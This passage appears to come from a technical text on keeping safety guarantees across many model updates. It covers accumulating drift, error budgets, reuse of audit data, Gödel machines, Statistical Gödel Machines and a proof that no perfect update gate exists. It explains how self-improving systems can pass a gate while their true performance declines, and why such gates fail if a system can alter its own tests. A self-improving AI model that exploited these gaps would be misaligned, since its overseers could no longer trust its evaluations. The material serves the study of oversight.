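### Harm from a series of allowed outputs

A checker that checks each output separately can also miss harm that comes from combining outputs. Suppose a company lets a model answer questions about salaries, and the checker releases a total only if it covers at least nine people. The model reports that ten employees earn $500,000 together, and later that nine of them earn $455,000 together. Both answers pass, but combined they reveal that the tenth employee earns $45,000.

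Reference-Tail Trust has a similar gap because its average limit applies to each call separately. The same 5% of papers could lose up to 63% of the probability of their correct class on every call.

The shield for the car avoids this problem because its rule applies to the situation after each command, not the command itself. The gap stays longer than the braking distance after any number of commands. A checker for salaries could work the same way by keeping a record of all earlier answers and blocking any new one that, combined with them, would reveal an individual's pay. But it would need one record for all users and all copies of the model, since two colleagues could each ask one question and combine the answers. It would also have to account for what they could learn elsewhere, because if the nine employees told each other their salaries, the first answer alone would be enough.

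## Do guarantees last over many updates?

If a developer proves a fixed property such as y ≤ 1.5 again for every new version of the small network, it holds for the hundredth version just as it did for the first, however far the weights have moved. A guarantee based on a safe weight region also lasts, provided every update ends inside the region. But many of the certificates in earlier sections only compare a new version with the one before it, so small permitted changes can add up.

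### Small changes add up

Suppose the developer of the small network accepts any update that changes the output by at most 0.1. Six updates each raise the coefficient of x₁ in unit a by 0.1, taking it from 1 to 1.6. All six pass the check, but the network now returns 1.6 on the input (1, 0), which exceeds its limit.

Limits on leakage have the same weakness. Twenty updates that may each change up to 5% of decisions can together change all of them if each changes a different 5%. If each update instead changed a random 5%, about 64% of decisions would change at least once. Usama and Qadir prove that the drift outside all the declared scopes is at most the sum of the individual updates' leakage, because if the latest model's decision on an input differs from the original model's, at least one update must have changed it.

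They also measured this drift by applying their medical, legal, policy and fact-editing updates to the same model, one after another. The last two columns give certified upper limits for the anchored updates.

| Model | Drift, plain | Drift, anchored | Limit from adding four certificates | Limit from comparing with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama | 41.1% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% |

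The last column shows the simplest remedy: keep the original model and compare every candidate with it directly. A 5% limit then applies to the total drift, even after a hundred updates. But useful changes outside the scopes also count toward the 5%, so the developer may eventually have to choose a new reference model. The guarantee also covers only inputs outside every scope declared so far, and that share of the traffic shrinks as scopes accumulate.

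Drug researchers call a similar decline "bio-creep". A new drug can win approval if it is not much worse than the current one, so a long series of approvals can lead to a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study the same danger in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One of their examples, ContaCT, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without blockages. Suppose an update may lower the detection rate by up to one percentage point if it correctly clears more of the scans without blockages. Ten updates could then reduce the detection rate to 77% without breaking the rule.

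Comparing each update with the first approved version would limit the total loss to one point. But if later versions reached a detection rate of 92%, this rule would still allow a drop to 86%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, accuracy often declined under simple rules that tested every update at the same error level. Rules that controlled errors over the whole series greatly reduced this risk and still approved most of the good updates.

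### An error budget for the whole series

Statistical tests can also pass a bad update by chance, and these chances add up. If twenty tests each have a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 100%, so together they guarantee nothing. Limiting each test to a 0.25% chance of error keeps the chance of any error at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

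Lowering the error level doesn't require much more data. The simplest test for 5% leakage needs 59 unchanged decisions at an error level of 5%, and 117 at 0.25%.

If the developer doesn't know how many updates there will be, they can give the k-th test a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first three shares are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The total never exceeds 5% because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all but the first and last terms in the sum cancel. The test for the hundredth update would need 239 inputs. This budget limits only the chance that at least one certificate is wrong, so after twenty updates, each correctly certified to have at most 5% leakage, every decision could still have changed.

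### Reusing the audit data

Labelled medical images are expensive, so developers would like to test many updates on the same ones. But a developer who adjusts a failed update until it passes may fit it to the quirks of those images. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, examine how to limit this overfitting. Their auditor tells the developer only whether each update passed.

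The developer then has one possible first update, two possible second updates (depending on whether the first passed), four possible third updates, and so on. Over 20 updates, that adds up to 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible updates. The audit data can influence only which of them the developer builds, so an auditor can treat them all as fixed in advance and divide the 5% by a million. In the simple leakage test, that requires 329 inputs, which can be reused for all 20 updates. Fresh data for each update would take 20 × 117 = 2,340 inputs. Reuse works only if the developer never learns which inputs caused a failure. The larger test is also very strict, since an update that leaks on only 1% of inputs would fail it 96% of the time.

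The number of possibilities grows faster when the developer trains several candidates and releases the best. Usama and Qadir show that with four candidates per round, the auditor has to divide the error level for round ten by 4¹⁰, again about a million. Alternatively, the auditor can use fresh traffic in every round. No correction is needed if the developer used the audit results only for reporting, and never to train a model or choose which one to release.

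Dividing the budget equally among all possible updates is wasteful because most of them will never exist. Feng and colleagues therefore reuse an approved update's share in later tests. This is safe because the aim is to avoid even one bad approval. If the approval was correct, its share wasn't needed, and if it was wrong, the error has already happened. A developer who is confident in every update can test the first at the full 5% and carry the whole amount forward after each approval, but the first rejection then ends the series. In their experiments, tests that recycled the budget in this way approved many more good updates than tests that divided it equally.

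### Machines that prove their own updates

Guarantees are harder to maintain when a system proposes its own updates, because it can produce many quickly and may learn what its examiner accepts. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a strict solution in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the reward it should maximise. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove this statement about one of them:

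expected future reward after switching now > expected future reward after continuing to search

When it succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the machine might find by waiting, so Schmidhuber concludes that a proven rewrite is the best available choice rather than a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The left-hand side covers everything that happens after the switch, including later rewrites, so the proof must account for long-term effects. All of this depends on the axioms being consistent and describing the world correctly.

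Some of these proofs could be easy. A machine might prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes, without calculating the reward in either case. But it must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and goals it could never prove that any change is beneficial.

Such proofs are rarely possible for learned systems. To justify fine-tuning a chatbot, the machine would need axioms about the people it will talk to and a proof of how billions of changed weights affect its future reward. Verifiers can't yet prove far simpler statements about whole language models. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that today's self-improving systems have replaced formal proofs with benchmarks and statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine,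 for example, rewrites its own code and judges the result with external benchmarks.

### Statistical tests instead of proofs

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep the requirement that every update must be an improvement, but accept statistical evidence for it. For each attempt, the system follows these steps:

1. It proposes candidates and compares them on development data.
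2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves a share of the error budget, such as 5%/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th attempt.
4. It scores both models on newly drawn examples and installs the candidate only if the test shows an improvement.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the candidate failed.

The chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however many attempts the system makes. If the scoring rule and the distribution of examples stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the true average score never falls. Bio-creep can't occur in this score, because the test makes no allowance for updates that are slightly worse. Performance on one group of inputs can still decline even if the average doesn't. The guarantee also requires that the system can't alter the test, the data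 access or the record of the budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher.

In one experiment, the system adjusted a numerical method for calculating integrals, and the researchers knew the true effect of every change. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted any change that looked better on eight examples, it made at least one bad change in 76.5% of trials. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, it made no bad changes and its final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also led to no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

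In a simulation with random gains and losses, separate 5% tests accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 3.4–4.0% of trials, while the Statistical Gödel Machine, with its stricter budget, did so in at most 0.2%. Nearly all of the errors it avoided were updates that made no difference. It also missed real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, it accepted 0.32 good updates per trial, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests.

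Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier. Each round trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates and tested the most promising one on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the current model was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current model was right, so the system installed it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but its counts in the test were 401 and 405, so the system kept the current model. By the end, accuracy on separate images had risen from 65.4% to 77.4%. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to measure its error rate over a long series.

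Over an unlimited series of attempts, the shrinking shares eventually stop progress if the evidence per attempt has a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests that use at most a fixed number of yes-or-no comparisons. Each attempt needs stronger evidence than the last, and eventually a sample of that size can almost never provide it. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens, and a developer may be able to avoid it by increasing the sample size over time.

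### Systems that can grow

An agent that adds memory, tools or new components to itself can increase the range of functions it is able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this undermines learning. It measures a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

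Suppose a classifier answers yes or no according to the sign of a polynomial in one variable. Polynomials of degree d can match any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 points. If the system keeps raising the degree because this improves the fit, it can match 100 training examples perfectly at degree 99, even if their labels are random. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the classifier will be right on new examples.

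According to one paper's main theorem, a system that updates itself can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the data distribution, if and only if the set of all classifiers it could reach through its updates has a finite VC dimension. Fine-tuning a ReLU network of fixed size always meets this condition, so the theorem matters mainly for systems that can keep expanding.

Wang and colleagues propose two checks for every update. The new model must stay within a family whose VC dimension is at most K, and its error on validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. With high probability, measured error is within ε of true error for every classifier in the family at once. The measurements for the old and new models can then each be off by at most ε, so the true error falls by at least τ.

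As with a safe weight region, one statistical correction covers every model the system might choose. The developer can therefore reuse the same validation data for any number of updates, provided nobody used those data to set K, ε or τ. The number of accepted updates is limited. For example, if the error starts at 30%, the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 updates.

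For large models, however, a small margin requires an impractical amount of validation data. The margin shrinks roughly like √(K/n) for n validation examples. If K were 100 million, a margin of one percentage point would require about a trillion examples, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also assumes that the data distribution never changes and that the system can't weaken the two checks.

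### Why no gate can be perfect

All these methods use a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each update. An ideal gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such gate exists for agents that can run arbitrary programs.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Suppose that a perfect gate V exists and always stops with an answer. Now consider a program q that does the following:

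1. Run the gate V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement. V's decision is wrong either way, so a perfect gate can't exist. The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can be written.

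Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If a randomised gate always stopped and was wrong about each proposal at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more probable answer. That program would always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate secret doesn't make it perfect either, although it makes q harder for an attacker to build.

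The task is still impossible if the gate only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one. Moser and colleagues verified the main theorems in Lean. They acknowledge that the result about accepting and rejecting is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

### A rising score that hides a decline

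A perfect gate becomes possible if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit T. The gate runs the old program and each of a limited number of candidates for T steps, and accepts a candidate that scores higher. Generating the candidates also needs a time limit. The trick with q now fails because q must run the gate before it can output anything. Running the gate takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

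But this gate is perfect only for the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to count toward the measured score. Each update makes the program solve one more task in time and fail one more task completely.

| Updates so far | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Failed | True score |
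|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's assessment of the measured score is correct every time, and none of the programs is trying to deceive it. A Statistical Gödel Machine with the same time limit could accept the same updates, because its guarantee also covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

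### What the theorem leaves possible

The impossibility proof needs programs with no limit on their running time. A feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, whatever its weights are. A program can therefore always determine whether an update preserves y ≤ 1.5, although the general problem is NP-complete and the search may take too long in practice. A language model that writes a limited number of tokens also always stops. The theorem applies to agents that can write and run code with no time limit, when the score depends on what that code eventually does. In practice, evaluations of these agents have time limits, so a misleading score is a more immediate concern than a program like q.

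The theorem also applies only to fully automatic gates. It doesn't cover gates that consult a person, though people can make mistakes too.

It also does not rule out a gate that never accepts a bad update. A gate that rejects every update qualifies. So does a gate that requires a proof, like the one in a Gödel machine, and it still allows some progress. However, such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that q is better than p under the score above may require proving that p never stops, and no sound proof system can do this for every program that runs forever. If the current version is safe, missing an improvement only limits progress, because the system keeps that version.
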